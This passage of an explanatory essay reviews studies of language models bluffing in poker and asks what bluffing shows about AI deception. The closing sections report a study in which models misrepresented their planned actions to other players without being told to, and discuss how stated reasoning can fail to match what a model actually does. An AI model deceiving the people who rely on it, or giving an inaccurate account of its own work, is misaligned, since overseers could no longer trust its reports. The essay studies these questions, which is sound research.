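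The study measures beliefs about the opponent and doesn't test bluffing, but it creates a problem for using a model's statements to decide whether it deceived someone. Ward's definition infers beliefs from behaviour, and for a model like Flash-Lite, using its stated beliefs instead could give a different answer.

### How often language models bluff

In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven language models play 1,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em against each other. They counted a bet or raise as a bluff if it came after the first shared cards appeared and the model had less than a 35% chance of winning. Another model then read the player's private reasoning and judged whether the player knew its hand was weak.

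Grok 4 had the highest score for bluffing. It bluffed six times, which was 5.5% of its bets and raises at that stage, and four of the bluffs made every remaining opponent fold. In all six cases, the judge decided that Grok knew its hand was weak. Six is well short of the 20 that Singla and colleagues require for full confidence in the score.

Individual hands are also less clear than the count suggests. In the bluff that Singla and colleagues describe at length, Grok had an ace and an 8, neither of which matched the shared cards. It called its hand "air", meaning worthless, and bet twice until DeepSeek V3.1 folded a king and a jack. But DeepSeek had not matched the shared cards either, so Grok was ahead with its ace. Grok intended to deceive DeepSeek by bluffing, but it did not give DeepSeek a false belief, because DeepSeek was right to think it was behind.

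In another hand, Kimi K2 had two hearts and there were three more on the table, according to the cards Singla and colleagues list. That makes a flush, but they write that Kimi mistook an unfinished flush for a complete one. Kimi was right about its hand, and the bet was not a bluff. Anyone counting bluffs has to get the strength of each hand right before considering what the player was thinking.

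Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, found that Claude Sonnet 4 bluffed much more often. Three copies of the model played each other in 20 sessions of up to 100 hands. Simple bluffs, meaning raises with weak hands, occurred in 14% to 25% of hands, depending on the conditions. This range can't be compared directly with Grok's 5.5%, which is a share of bets and raises rather than of hands.

Some of the copies could keep notes between hands. One wrote that an opponent called Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn", then raised three times with a 9 and a 6 and made Doyle fold. Bluffs based on a description of the opponent occurred in 12% to 18% of hands when the players had notes, and in none when they didn't. The difference comes partly from the method, because Lin and Hou looked for the players' opinions of each other in those notes.

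These are attempts at exploitative play, but the players' opinions of each other were not very accurate. Of 56 descriptions they wrote, 55% pointed in the right direction, which is not significantly better than chance. A model can convincingly justify a bluff by citing a habit that the opponent doesn't have.

Other models hardly seem to consider bluffing. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested OpenAI models in Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how often a digit appears in everyone's hidden numbers combined. It reports that two of them chose their bids by a fixed calculation and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing.

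### How far language models are from equilibrium

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, played language models against a poker program that is close to equilibrium, for 5,000 hands each. These are some of the results, adjusted for luck, in big blinds per 100 hands:

| Player | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −31 |
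| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60 |
| Always folds | −65 |
| GPT-4 | −136 |

For comparison, a strong professional might win about 5 per 100 hands against ordinary opposition. The best models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and newer models are now available, so the gap may already be smaller. Grok 4, the best bluffer in Poker Arena by Singla and colleagues' measure, did little better here than a player who always folds.

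The test does not measure whether the models bluff at the right rate, because, as Provost and colleagues point out, an equilibrium opponent does not punish wrong frequencies. The 16 big blinds that GPT-5.3 lost therefore come from plain errors. Some of these probably began when it misread its own cards, which happened about 2% of the time.

Provost and colleagues found that the models mix their choices too little. When the opponent raised before any shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could fold anything weaker. It seemed to look for the best move for each hand separately, without taking into account how it would have played other hands, which bluffing requires.

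*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) measures this sort of error by summing the differences between the probabilities that a model and a near-equilibrium program give each action. Training with the program's solutions reduced the total from 0.211 to 0.100. With two actions, a total of 0.2 would mean bluffing 60% of the time when 50% was correct, and 0.1 would mean bluffing 55% of the time. The paper notes that language models can discuss bluffing fluently and still get the frequencies wrong.

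### Whether the reasons match the moves

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model score how well five other models' actions followed from their reasoning. Across two kinds of poker, the models averaged between 1.53 and 1.88 out of 2. They were older models, such as o4-mini and the small Qwen2.5-3B, and each average is based on about 20 examples.

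In one example, Qwen2.5-3B had a 3 and a 10, reasoned that the hand was weak and that it should fold, and then raised. The raise seems to have been a mistake, because nothing in the model's reasoning explains it. But someone who saw only the cards and the raise would call it a bluff, and the judge in Poker Arena might also call it intentional, because the reasoning included that the hand was weak.

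Knowing that a hand is weak is therefore not enough to show intent. A better test would be to change the circumstances, for example by telling the model that its opponent never folds, and check whether it stops bluffing. Ann would stop at once. This test is close to Ward's test of intention, and it doesn't rely on the model to describe its own motives accurately.

### Conduct outside games

Even a model that passed this test would show only that it can bluff when the task calls for it. Poker Arena instructed its players to win as many chips as possible and to consider how their opponents saw them, and told them that their reasoning was private. In people, too, skill at bluffing in cards is not a reliable guide to honesty elsewhere.

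Games may also bring out behaviour that models have learned from text about games. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) compared models' messages with their actions in simple strategic games and found that the models sometimes misrepresented their planned actions without being told to. The paper suggests that the models may have memorised the structure of such games or adopted a deceptive character to suit the situation. Either explanation would make the results a poor guide to how the same model behaves in other settings, such as when it reports on its own work.

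The measurements of belief have the same limit. Joshi warns that the Regent Chess study doesn't show that a model's performance there predicts its performance elsewhere. To learn whether a system deceives the people who rely on it, researchers have to test it where those people expect the truth and the system could gain by misleading them. In poker, a system can gain by misleading its opponents, but they don't expect the truth from it.
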